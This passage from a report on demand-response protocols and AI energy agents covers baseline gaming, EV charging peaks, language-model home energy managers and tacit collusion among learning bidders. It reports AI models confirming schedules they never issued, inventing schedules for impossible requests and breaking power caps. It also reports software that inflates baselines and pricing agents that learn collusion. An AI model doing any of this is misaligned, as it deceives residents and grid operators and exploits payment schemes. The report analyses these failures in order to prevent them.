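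Programmes can make payment conditional on compliance or penalise failure to comply. In Western Australia, owners of new small solar systems must accept remote control if they want payment for the power they export. Contract penalties suit companies that promise a demand reduction in advance. PJM's weak results in a summer without the usual fines are some evidence, though not proof, that these penalties matter.

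Enforcement can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. After the August 2024 drill in South Australia, about 28,000 systems had to start exporting again. Nearly all did so within a day, but 26 took more than a month, and six appeared not to have recovered by May 2025. Nobody was clearly responsible for repairing them.

### Paying for a reduction

A meter alone can show whether a site has exceeded an export limit. To pay for a reduction in demand, the buyer also needs a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used.

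Suppose an aggregator pays the Baltimore house $1 for each kilowatt-hour it saves between 16:15 and 21:30. The baseline is the house's average use during the same hours on the previous five weekdays. If the house used 15, 17, 16, 18 and 14 kilowatt-hours on those days, the baseline is 16. On the day of the event, the house uses 6 kilowatt-hours, so it saves 10 and earns $10.

Suppose the energy manager expects an event next week. The car needs 7 kilowatt-hours a day and normally charges overnight. For five days the energy manager charges it in the early evening instead, then returns to overnight charging on the day of the event.

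| | Normal charging | Charging moved to raise the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 kWh | 23 kWh |
| Use during the event | 6 kWh | 6 kWh |
| Measured reduction | 10 kWh | 17 kWh |
| Payment | $10 | $17 |
| Real reduction | 10 kWh | 10 kWh |

The household earns $7 more for the same reduction, and it has added load on five evenings when the grid may already have been short of power. Moving the charging costs it nothing on a flat tariff. A conformance test or a signature on the readings wouldn't reveal the problem, because every OpenADR message is valid and every meter reading is accurate.

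Changing the formula helps only partly. A longer baseline period makes the trick more expensive, but also makes the estimate less accurate when the weather changes. Many buyers correct for a hot day by comparing the hours just before the event with the same hours on earlier days. That correction rewards an energy manager for switching on the car charger shortly before the event.

A large American case followed the same pattern. In 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, approved a settlement with the Rumford Paper Company over a mill in Maine. The mill normally generated much of its own power. In 2007, while New England's grid operator was measuring the mill's baseline, the mill ran its generator at a lower level and bought more electricity from the grid. It then returned to normal operation and collected payments for the apparent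 reduction. Days on which the operator accepted the mill's offer did not count towards a new baseline, so the inflated baseline lasted for months.

The company settled, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million, so no court tested FERC's account. To establish what had happened, investigators had to look at how the mill normally ran its generator. The messages between the mill and the grid operator would not have included that information.

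This kind of enforcement may work less well against software that manages many small customers. An extra $7 from one house is not worth investigating, but an aggregator that gained it from 100,000 houses would collect $700,000 from a single event. FERC's rule against market manipulation also requires intent or recklessness, which is hard to show if a planning program found the trick while minimising bills, without being told to cheat. A contract can avoid this problem by letting the buyer recalculate the payment whenever the baseline proves unrepresentative, whatever the reason.

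## Simulations and experiments: many devices and AI agents acting at once

A household can game a scheme by inflating its baseline, but a scheme can also fail when every participant behaves as intended. Energy agents that receive the same price tend to act at the same time, and the local wires may not be able to carry the combined load.

### A hundred chargers behind one transformer

Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can supply 400 kW. Each home has a 7 kW charger and a car that needs 7 kilowatt-hours, or one hour of charging. Electricity is cheap from midnight to 05:00, and everything else in the homes draws 50 kW in total. If every charger starts at midnight, the load is:

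```
100 × 7 kW + 50 kW = 750 kW
```

This is nearly twice what the transformer can supply. At 01:00 the cars are full and the load drops back to 50 kW, with four hours of cheap electricity left.

Now suppose each charger picks a start time at random between midnight and 04:00. From 01:00 to 04:00, a charger is running at a given moment only if it started within the previous hour, which has a probability of one in four. On average, 25 chargers run at once and draw 175 kW, and at any moment there is about a 98% probability that no more than 34 are running. All the cars are full by 05:00, no household pays more, and the chargers don't need to communicate with each other.

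This works only if the window is long compared with the charging time:

| Random start window | Energy per car | Most chargers running at once | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 kWh | 100 | 750 kW |
| 10 minutes | 7 kWh | 100 | 750 kW |
| 1 hour | 7 kWh | 100, briefly at 01:00 | 750 kW |
| 4 hours | 7 kWh | About 25 on average, seldom more than 34 | About 225 kW on average, seldom more than 288 kW |
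| 4 hours | 28 kWh | 100, briefly at 04:00 | 750 kW |

### Evidence of new peaks

The worked example resembles a simulation of a real Danish network in *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (Christensen, Jørgensen and Ma, 2025). In the simulation, 126 homes behind a 400 kW transformer each had an electric car, and every charger sought the cheapest hours. The load exceeded the transformer's rating for 587 hours in the year and peaked at 1,342 kW, more than three times the rating.

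*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of cars that respond to prices, and almost all of them found a new peak. Only six used field experiments or meter data. In one of these, a randomised experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta, Bailey and colleagues paid a small reward for off-peak charging and calculated the load on hypothetical transformers serving ten cars each. With the reward, overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133%, and the total number more than doubled. A field experiment at public chargers in Utrecht found no new peak, but the operator had capped charging in the cheapest periods to prevent one.

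Hirth argues that the simulations nevertheless exaggerate the problem, because 34 of the 38 treat the wholesale price as fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, that hour stops being the cheapest, and charging spreads out. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car whose charging follows the price. The local peak rose by 260% more than the growth in consumption would explain when prices were fixed, but by only 5% when prices responded to the charging.

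This is a strong objection to forecasts of nationwide overload, but it is less reassuring about any particular street. The model assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth concedes that, anecdotally, today's retailers don't. It also assumes that cars are spread evenly across the country. When only a quarter of local networks had so many cars, the peak in those networks rose by about three quarters, even with responsive prices. And a tariff that always becomes cheap at midnight doesn't adjust to how much charging happens that night, so the worked example still holds for it.

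### Random delays

The protocols already have fields for random delays. An OpenADR 3 event can include a "randomizeStart" value, a period of random delay that a client may apply. IEEE 2030.5 has a field of the same name, limited to one hour in either direction. In OCPP 2.1, a charging schedule can include a maximum random delay.

Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random period of up to 10 minutes by default, a limit that can be raised remotely to 30 minutes.

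As the table shows, a 10-minute delay does not reduce the transformer's peak, but it helps the national grid. A million 7 kW chargers then add about 700 MW a minute instead of 7 GW at once, which gives power stations time to respond. Even the one-hour maximum delay in IEEE 2030.5 would be too short to protect the transformer.

Random delays also work only if the software really chooses them at random. If the cheap period is short, a home energy manager that minimises the bill does better by always choosing a delay of zero. A network company with detailed meter data could detect this cheating over several nights. One prompt start could be chance, but a charger that follows the rule with a 10-minute window has only a one in 100,000 chance of starting within the first minute on five nights in a row.

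### Local limits, staggered prices and deadlines

A local limit protects the transformer directly. In the worked example, 350 kW is available for charging. If each charger may draw no more than 3.5 kW, all 100 can start at midnight and finish at 02:00, and the load never exceeds 400 kW. But somebody has to calculate that limit and have the authority to impose it. Germany's section 14a gives network operators that authority, but they cannot limit a charger to less than 4.2 kW, and at that level the 100 homes would still draw 470 kW.

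Christensen and colleagues tested a more selective method, in which the network operator runs an aggregator:

1. Each charger sends the aggregator a charging plan and the car's departure time.
2. The aggregator adds the plans to a forecast of the homes' other electricity use.
3. If the total exceeds 400 kW, it picks the car with the most "laxity", meaning the most time to spare before departure.
4. It moves that car's charging to another time with spare capacity, preferring cheap hours, and repeats the process until the overload has gone.

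This eliminated all 587 hours of overload and raised the average cost of charging by 1.8%. Compensating the owners for the difference cost the aggregator about 6,000 Danish kroner a year, while strengthening the transformer would have cost at least 115,800 kroner. These are best-case results, because the simulation assumes that every household takes part, nobody overrides the schedule and the forecast of household load is perfect. The overloads might return if more than about 30% of the cars had no flexibility.

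The method also relies on truthful departure times. An energy agent that prefers its original plan could report an early departure to avoid being moved. Alexeenko and Bitar (2021), in *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, addressed this by paying for flexibility in a trial with 34 car owners in New York State. Owners chose a deadline for each session, and the discount grew with the slack:

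```
slack = deadline − energy needed / maximum charging rate
```

A car that needs 20 kilowatt-hours within 10 hours and can charge at 5 kW has six hours of slack. The discount reached its maximum, 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, at ten hours of slack. Over 15 months, owners let the system delay their charging by more than eight hours on average, and on most days the system greatly reduced or eliminated the cars' contribution to the peak. In the Adaptive Charging Network project, which offered no such reward, drivers often gave departure times that were hours too early. The trial was small and its participants were volunteers, but it is evidence that a well-designed payment can get drivers to provide information that a protocol can only request.

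The remaining remedy is to stagger prices. If the cheap rate began at midnight for 25 of the 100 homes and an hour later for each further group of 25, no more than 25 chargers would run at once. OpenADR can do this by sending separate events to each group. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) summarises a simulation in which 34 of 56 transformers overloaded when all cars started charging as the cheap period began, compared with 5 under a flat rate. Staggered start times avoided the overloads. But with staggered prices, neighbours would pay different rates at the same moment, which may conflict with rules against discriminatory tariffs.

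All these remedies work with simple software, but most need information about the local network that an individual household doesn't have. More intelligent chargers would not solve the problem by themselves, because better price forecasts could make the agents' choices even more alike.

### Language models as home energy managers

Researchers have begun using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to schedule home appliances. The appeal is that a resident can type "the car must be ready before work" instead of filling in technical settings.

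El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025), in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, tested how well three openly available AI models could schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. In each test, one copy of the model coordinated the work and consulted three others, each responsible for one appliance. The models used real Austrian electricity prices, but they issued commands as text in a custom format, and the system saved the schedules to files rather than sending them to physical appliances. The researchers compared the results with those of a conventional optimiser, which calculates the cheapest possible schedule.

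All three models scheduled the washing machine perfectly in all five runs. With all three appliances, Llama-3.3-70B again succeeded in all five, but Qwen-3-32B succeeded in only one and GPT-OSS-120B in none. The failures were mostly incomplete schedules rather than dangerous ones. When asked for the most expensive three hours of the day, no model answered correctly without further instructions, although each had a tool that could calculate the answer.

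Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, with five models, 12 days of British half-hourly prices and more than 1,100 simulated runs. They compared structured commands, which have fixed names and fields, with free text. With structured commands, four models scheduled all three appliances in every run, and the fifth did so in 97% of runs. Every model was less reliable with free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only half its free-text runs. In most of its failed single-appliance runs, it wrote the user a fluent confirmation but issued no command.

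Qwen-3-32B, which had succeeded in one run in five in the earlier study, succeeded in all 36 runs with structured commands. The two systems differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that poor communication caused some of the failures that had looked like poor planning. This supports using strict message formats like those in energy protocols.

Most of the models handled ordinary days easily. Scenarios in which the cheapest schedule broke a rule were a more important test. In one, the flexible appliances could draw no more than 9 kW together, so the 7.4 kW car charger could not run at the same time as the washing machine or the dishwasher. In another, no schedule could meet the request, and the correct response was to report this. Jonah and colleagues ran each scenario with a basic prompt and with a prompt stating that hard limits take priority over cost.

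| Model | Complied, all conflict tests | Kept to the 9 kW cap (basic / guided prompt) | Reported an impossible request (basic / guided prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 83% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 100% / 100% | 17% / 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 0% |

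On ordinary days, GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest schedule in every run but broke the power cap every time. Ranking the models by electricity bill alone would have put it first. Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 sometimes invented schedules for impossible requests. When a car had to be ready by 06:30 with no time to spare, even the two best models consistently gave the correct deadline but started charging half an hour too late.

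All five models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, so these failure rates are probably out of date. A more lasting concern is that a model can give a correct explanation and still issue a wrong command, so nobody can check such an agent by reading its reasoning. Jonah and colleagues recommend that a separate program with fixed rules check every schedule before any appliance acts on it. This is regimentation, which a charging station already provides for one rule when it enforces its own power limit.

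The conventional optimiser solved each day in under a second and respected every limit. A safer design might use the language model only to interpret the resident's request and have the optimiser plan the schedule, as several earlier systems did.

Neither study tested more than one home. The best agents came within a few per cent of the lowest possible cost over a week. But if 100 identical homes used such an agent on the same tariff, they would all charge in the same hours. An agent can therefore score perfectly in these tests and still contribute to the overload in the worked example.

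### Agents between the grid and its customers

*B2G-Agent* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to handle communication between a network operator and the managers of large buildings. An operator might ask for less load at one point on the network. One agent translates the request into terms a building manager can use, a second simulates the building and the network, and a third checks the result before the system sends it. The messages follow a custom format.

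The system succeeded on 69% of 200 artificial tasks, compared with 38% for a single agent. Not every failure would have done harm, since the third agent is meant to hold back faulty messages. The test also avoids real disagreement between the operator and the building, because when the system optimises for both, the task fixes in advance how much weight each side's costs receive, and neither side's agent has to bargain.

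*LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (De Curtò, 2026) includes conflicting interests in its simulation. A language model writes requests to reduce load, and simulated households with different personalities decide whether to cooperate or to benefit from others' efforts. Without the model's influence, about half cooperated. But a language model also helps decide how the households respond, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real customers or commercial software would behave.

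Among these experiments, the work on charging stations comes closest to one of the three protocols. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes agents that diagnose faults at charging stations and repair them by software where possible. Cherifi, a consultant, trained the underlying models on material about OCPP 1.6 and 2.0.1, among other sources. The general-purpose model answered 45% of questions about OCPP correctly before the training, and the smaller, specialised model answered 92% correctly afterwards.

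An agent acts without approval only if its calibrated confidence is at least 90%, and a human must approve anything critical to safety. In a controlled test, the system resolved 78% of 18,000 labelled incidents on its own, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. If that rate applies to all the incidents, there were almost 700 false alarms or unnecessary actions. Cherifi puts the rate for human experts at 6%, so the agents may be no worse than people, but they could repeat a mistake across thousands of stations before anyone noticed.

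The comparison with older software is less convincing. Cherifi's rule-based baseline resolved no incidents by itself, but the same paper cites commercial rule-based systems that reportedly resolve up to 80% of problems remotely. None of the results come from stations in public use.

### Agents connected to grid software

Engineers have also connected language models to grid simulators through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI models access to software tools. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) makes a simulator for local grids available as 36 tools, such as one that calculates voltages and one that adjusts a transformer's settings. The model can use only these tools and cannot run its own code. The server checks the form of each call before carrying it out, and if a call fails, it returns a hint to help the model try again. Analyses that had taken hours of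 programming finished in under two minutes, with the same numerical results.

Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, connected agents to PSS/E, a simulator that transmission planners use. They built one version with OpenAI's software and another with Anthropic's Claude Code, and both completed a set of representative studies. Both versions used the same MCP server, which is modest evidence for open protocols, although the two did not interact with each other.

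In both projects, a mistake affects only a model of the grid, not the grid itself. Live control would need stronger checks. Grid-Orch's server can reject a call with a missing field, but a correctly formed call to disconnect the wrong equipment would pass that check.

Liu and colleagues wrote fixed programs for three complex tasks to reduce the risk of missed steps. The model chooses which program to run, and the program sets the order of the steps. This leaves the model less freedom than a list of separate tools would, and it seems sensible for any work where the order matters.

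### Collusion without an agreement

The failures described so far came from error or coincidence. Agents that adapt through experience may also learn not to compete, because they earn more that way. When companies keep prices high without agreeing to, economists call it tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms could learn to do this in a simulated market, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

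In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for the same behaviour among four electricity generators in a small simulated network. Each generator's software chose its bids and learned from its own profits and the public prices for 100,000 rounds. The researchers created 18 versions of the market with different demand, costs and network limits, then studied three suspicious cases more closely.

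High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a generator behind a congested line can charge more without anybody's help. The researchers therefore applied three tests:

1. They forced one agent to abandon its learned strategy and take the largest immediate profit. In two of the three cases, its rivals responded with lower bids that cut its profits, and later returned to their earlier bids.
2. They retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for future profit. The punishment disappeared in those two cases, although bids stayed fairly high.
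3. They let every agent in turn chase its best immediate profit. In the same two cases, the first to do so gained briefly, but profits then generally fell below their earlier level.

Two of the three cases therefore fit tacit collusion, while network congestion probably explains the high prices in the third. Bids in the first two stayed high even without the punishment, so congestion was part of the cause there too.

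This shows that collusion is possible, but not how common it would be. The researchers chose the 18 cases because they looked suspicious, so two out of 18 does not indicate how often collusion would occur in general. All four agents also used the same learning method, and the software that evaluated their choices during training could use information about the whole market. Competing companies would not normally train their software together, and agents they develop separately might not settle into such a pattern as easily.

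A protocol would do little to prevent this collusion, since every bid in the simulation was valid. The public prices that help honest participants plan also let the agents detect when a rival has changed its strategy. A market monitor would also struggle to prove collusion, because the clearest test was to force one agent to change its bids and watch the others, and a monitor cannot easily force a real company to change its bids.

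The home energy managers in the earlier experiments paid for electricity but received no payment for reducing demand, so they had no baseline to inflate. Their results therefore cannot show whether a language model would discover the trick that FERC alleged at the Rumford mill.

### Agents from rival makers

Few experiments test agents from different makers using the same real protocol, although this situation matters most for open standards. El Makroum and colleagues used the same model for the coordinator and its three specialist agents. In *EnergyTwin* (Muszynski, Walużenicz and colleagues, 2025), a simulator for small local grids, agents for batteries and other equipment negotiate by answering calls for offers. But one team wrote all the agents, which use a general-purpose negotiation standard instead of an energy protocol.

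These designs leave out misunderstandings like those that made E.ON's and Ellevio's events incompatible, because a single team will usually interpret a vague rule the same way throughout its software. The results therefore probably understate how often independently built agents would misunderstand each other, and they cannot show whether such agents would exploit the protocol's gaps against one another.

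A better experiment could use existing free software, such as OpenLEADR and EVerest. Several teams could each build a home energy manager, with its own model and a real incentive to lower its owner's bill, and connect it to a shared server and a simulated street. The organisers could then send two overlapping events, pay for reductions against a baseline, and count the overloads, false reports and broken limits.

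## What theory says a protocol can and cannot enforce

For about thirty years, researchers in multi-agent systems have studied how to write rules for programs they did not build and cannot inspect. They disagree about whether a system should make violations impossible and what a message between two programs means.

### Software that admits only legal moves

An electronic institution is a computer system in which agents from different makers deal with each other only through messages, and the system checks every message against its rules. D'Inverno, Luck and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Open Systems*, use a Spanish fish market as an example. With rising bids, an auction there could work like this:

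1. An agent registers and receives the role of buyer.
2. It enters a "scene", such as an auction, with its own rules about who may send which message and when.
3. It sends a bid. If the bid is no higher than the previous one, the system rejects it and the auction continues unchanged.
4. If the agent wins, the system deducts the price from its credit.

The agent still decides whether to bid and how much. The main argument for this design is certainty for the seller, who doesn't need to know who built the buyers because even a dishonest one can do only what the rules permit. OpenADR's server gives the same kind of protection when it rejects a household's attempt to cancel an event.

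### The case for leaving violation possible

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) compares two ways to play chess. A chess program regiments the rules by offering no way to move a rook diagonally. In a live match, a player can make the illegal move, and a referee has to notice it and order the player to take it back. The paper gives two reasons why an institution might prefer the second arrangement.

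A protocol can enforce some rules only by making its users wait. A postal service could guarantee that nobody ends up with a damaged parcel, but only if the deliverer waited while each customer opened theirs. Similarly, a network operator could insist on approving every charging session in advance, but drivers would then have to wait for a server, and a failed connection would stop them charging at all.

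The other reason is that breaking a rule is sometimes useful. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency. A regimented rule allows such exceptions only if its author foresaw them. Grossi and colleagues add that when agents can cheat, a record of not cheating is informative to others. The Western Australian retailer Synergy uses records this way when it excludes poorly performing manufacturers' systems from the capacity it promises.

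The two camps disagree less than this suggests. In their joint paper *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues accept that institutions built on constraints severely limit agents' autonomy. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few rules and enforce the rest.

Enforcement needs more rules than regimentation does. For a limit on car charging, they could be:

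- A substantive norm: the charger must not draw more than 4.2 kW while a limit applies.
- A check norm: the network operator must compare meter readings with the limits every month.
- A reaction norm: the operator must withdraw the discount on network charges from a household that exceeded a limit.

Some failures in the field look like missing norms of the second or third kind. In summer 2025, PJM's customers had a duty to perform and meters recorded whether they did, but PJM could call on them without triggering fines, and performance averaged 67%. In Australia, network companies said that nobody had formally assigned the job of checking.

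The effect of a sanction also depends on the kind of agent. A simple controller cannot respond to a fine, but its developer can, and the fine gives the developer a reason to redesign the product. Software that reasons about rules can treat the fine as one more cost. If cheating earns it $7 and it expects to be caught one time in ten, a fine below $70 will not deter it. A penalty that deters one maker's agent may not deter another's. This is another reason to aim sanctions at companies, whose interests are better known than their software's.

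### When the message is not the act

Sending a bid in an electronic fish market is bidding, but on a grid, sending a message and drawing power are separate acts, and a protocol can directly block only the message. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes this point about buildings. A checking program between the software and the equipment can stop a command that would break a limit, but it relies on a model to predict the command's effect, and the limit may still be exceeded.

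For example, a checker might refuse a command to start a car charger because the transformer is already carrying 395 of its 400 kW. The neighbours then switch on their ovens, and the load reaches 410 kW. The checker has regimented the command but not the transformer's limit. Ghoroghi therefore wants monitoring to continue after each decision, and equipment to have a safe fallback when the checker refuses a command. Default settings in IEEE 2030.5 provide a similar fallback when a connection fails.

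When agents share capacity and the checker approves requests in the order they arrive, agents gain by asking early, because each approval leaves less for the others. A home energy manager that plans ahead might reserve capacity at noon for 18:00, even though it may not need it. Preventing this takes a rule for dividing the capacity, and designing that rule is more a question of incentives than of message formats.

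### What a message means

Suppose the aggregator asks the house in Baltimore to save 10 kilowatt-hours, and the house replies "agree". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association that had 56 members in 2002, wrote a standard to define such replies. FIPA (2002) defined each type of message by what its sender believes and intends. The basic type is "inform":

```
i informs j that φ
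  condition for sending:  B_i φ  and not  B_i (Bif_j φ or Uif_j φ)
  intended effect:        B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that agent i believes φ. The rest of the condition means that i does not already think j has a firm or uncertain view on φ. "Agree" builds on this. The sender informs the receiver that it intends to do something once a stated condition holds.

Under this definition, the house's reply is correct if, when it replies, the house intends to save the electricity. If it then uses as much as usual, it may have lied or changed its mind, and meter readings cannot show which. FIPA recognised that agents might want to be insincere but put such cases outside the standard's scope.

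Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built differently. One home energy manager may be a table of fixed rules, another an optimiser and a third a language model, and they share no component that an inspector could read as an intention. The language model's own account would not be reliable evidence either, since Jonah and colleagues found models that confirmed a schedule to the user but issued no command. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) treats this as a fatal flaw in FIPA's definitions, because a standard is worthless if nobody can test compliance with it.

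Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) compares this to a football match, where a referee who calls "foul" changes the state of the game but a player who shouts it does not. In a sale, the seller's offer commits the seller to supply the goods if the buyer accepts, and accepting commits the buyer to pay. Anyone who sees the messages can work out who owes what, without knowing what either agent believes.

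*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* accepts that outsiders generally cannot determine an agent's mental state, but objects that commitments were not yet formalised or understood well enough. That objection is weaker now that researchers have developed precise languages for commitments, including deadlines. FIPA's definitions could still work for a company that builds all its own agents and can inspect them, but Singh's argument seems decisive for agents with different owners.

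### One energy event as a commitment

*Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) describes a commitment with four elements:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

If the condition comes to hold, the debtor owes the creditor the result. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, use a fuller form with deadlines. One event creates the commitment, a second "detaches" it (the condition has come true, so the debtor must now act), and a third discharges it. The request to the Baltimore house on 2 July could become two linked commitments:

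```
commitment Reduction: house to aggregator
  create     household enrols
  detach     event reaches the house by 15:45
  discharge  meter shows at most 6 kWh used from 16:15 to 21:30

commitment Payment: aggregator to house
  create     household enrols
  detach     Reduction is discharged
  discharge  aggregator pays $10 within 30 days
```

The figure of 6 kilowatt-hours is 10 less than an agreed baseline of 16. The house's duty can then end in several ways:

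| What happens | Status of the house's commitment |
|---|---|
| The event arrives at 15:50 | Expired: the house owes nothing |
| The event arrives on time and the meter shows 6 kWh | Discharged: the aggregator now owes $10 |
| The event arrives on time and the meter shows 9 kWh | Violated |
| The aggregator withdraws the request at 16:00 | Released |

Unlike an OpenADR event, the commitment itself shows that compliance is compulsory, so software could weigh the duty against its other goals.

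Commitments still leave room for honest disagreement. Suppose the aggregator's server posts the event at 15:40, but the house's router is down until 16:00. The aggregator concludes that the house must reduce its use, but the house's agent hasn't received the event. King and colleagues require that whenever the creditor considers a commitment active, the debtor can reach the same conclusion. Their method adds messages that pass on the missing information. In this example, the house's agent could acknowledge the event, and its duty would begin only then. But an agent could avoid the duty by staying silent, so the contract has to settle who bears the risk of a missing acknowledgement.

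Somebody also has to judge whether the house has kept its commitment. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a task counts as discharged only when the agent that delegated it has verified the evidence. That rule would suit this contract badly, because the aggregator would be judging a reduction it has to pay for, so an independent meter reading is safer. In the same paper, insufficient evidence alone is not a violation. This is sensible, since a meter reading can be lost even when the house has kept its commitment.

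Commitments remove the need to know what an agent intends, but the payment still depends on the baseline, which no meter can measure.

### Paying for truthful reports

A household that reports its own baseline has a reason to exaggerate it. A message format doesn't prevent this, because a field that accepts 10 kilowatt-hours also accepts 17. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. A scheme is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best choice.

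*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) begins with a simple scheme. Each customer reports how much flexible use it could give up, and the aggregator calls on some customers at random. Customers who are called earn a reward for every reported kilowatt-hour they do not use. The others must use as much as they reported or pay a penalty on the shortfall.

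Suppose the house really has 10 kilowatt-hours of flexible use and a one in ten chance of a call. The reward is $1 per kilowatt-hour, and both the penalty and the price of electricity are 20 cents.

| Reported reduction | Expected payment without a penalty | Expected payment with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh (true) | 0.1 × $10 = $1.00 | 0.1 × $10 = $1.00 |
| 17 kWh (overstated) | 0.1 × $17 = $1.70 | 0.1 × $17 − 0.9 × 7 × $0.20 = $0.44 |

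Without the penalty, exaggerating earns 70 cents more. With it, exaggerating costs 56 cents. The penalty makes honesty the better choice as long as calls are rare enough:

```
probability of a call ≤ electricity price / (reward + electricity price)
                      = 0.20 / 1.20
                      = 1/6
```

A higher penalty would not relax this condition, because a household that is not called can avoid any penalty by running the oven with the door open until its use matches its report. The extra electricity costs only 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The aggregator therefore has to enrol at least six times the reduction it needs. The scheme also works poorly in an emergency that requires every customer to respond, like PJM's on 2 July, because customers who expect to be called risk nothing by exaggerating their reports.

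The proof assumes that every flexible kilowatt-hour is worth the same to the household, up to an exact limit that the household knows. *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) assumes instead that each additional kilowatt-hour is worth gradually less as use rises. Under its contract, customers truthfully report how far they can reduce their use, but their reported baselines become truthful only as the probability of being called on to reduce approaches zero. A real household also doesn't know exactly what it will use tomorrow, so an honest customer would sometimes pay the penalty.

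Ghoroghi cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem about a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private. In general, no set of rules can at once make them truthful, ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, leave both willing to take part and balance its own budget. Designers of payment rules therefore have to choose what to give up. The simple scheme above gives up some efficiency because it calls on houses at random instead of choosing those that would mind least.

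### Four conditions for a rule to work

Suppose a protocol's rule is meant to restrain an agent that would profit from breaking it. Sanctions can make the agent comply only if four conditions hold:

1. The parties can describe the action in a shared vocabulary. An electronic institution needs a common language for its subject matter, and E.ON and Ellevio lacked one for power limits. A fixed message format isn't enough, a weakness that *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) also finds in the Model Context Protocol.
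2. Somebody can observe whether the agent complied. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, treat this as a problem for whoever implements a norm, separate from writing it. Export limits meet this condition, but baselines do not.
3. Somebody can identify the agent. The OCPP management systems that accepted an identity number as proof fail this test.
4. Somebody can impose a cost that matters to the agent or its owner, and that exceeds the gain from breaking the rule after allowing for the chance of escaping detection.

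Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, so it needs no penalty, but the system has to recognise the act before it takes effect and control every route to it. The system may not need to identify the agent. A French relay, for example, blocks any water heater connected to it. An agent that gains from following a rule, like the Australian batteries in "passive mode", needs neither regimentation nor penalties.

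Five rules from the energy protocols show how unevenly these conditions hold:

| Rule | How it holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenADR 3: only the aggregator's software may create, change or delete an event | Regimented | The server rejects requests that the sender's access token does not permit |
| OCPP: the cars at a station SHALL NOT together draw more than the station maximum | Regimented | The station controls the supply, provided its own software works correctly |
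| CSIP: an inverter SHALL follow the control with the highest priority | Sanctioned, by means outside the protocol | A utility can refuse to connect uncertified inverters, and a network company can act against installers whose sites fail |
| IEEE 2030.5: each service provider should choose a suitable primacy for its programs | Neither | The standard leaves "suitable" to the provider's judgement |
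| OpenADR 3: a VEN forecasts how much load it can shed, if the program requires it | Neither | Nobody else can observe the true amount in advance |

The regimented rules cover messages that a server can reject and current that a station controls. The unenforced rules require restraint or honesty from a party with its own interests, and each needs a different remedy. The primacy rule fails the first condition, so an authority has to define what deserves priority or assign the primacy numbers itself, as a utility does under CSIP. The forecast rule fails the second condition. Stricter wording in OpenADR would not help, so the program's contract has to deter exaggeration, for example with random calls and a penalty for shortfalls.

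## Protocols for general-purpose AI agents compared with energy protocols

General-purpose AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out many kinds of task, now have their own open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent uses a tool such as a database or a booking system, and researchers have used it to connect language models to grid simulators. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines how one agent delegates work to another.

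The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A have both spread quickly. MCP's main software development kits, the ready-made code that programmers use to build on it, get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

### One call to a tool

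Suppose the home battery in Baltimore stops charging, and the resident asks an AI assistant to book a repair. A local repair company offers its booking system through an MCP server. The assistant's application contains a client, which exchanges messages with that server. Under the latest version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, the exchange has four steps:

1. Discovery: the client asks for the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. One tool is called "book_visit".
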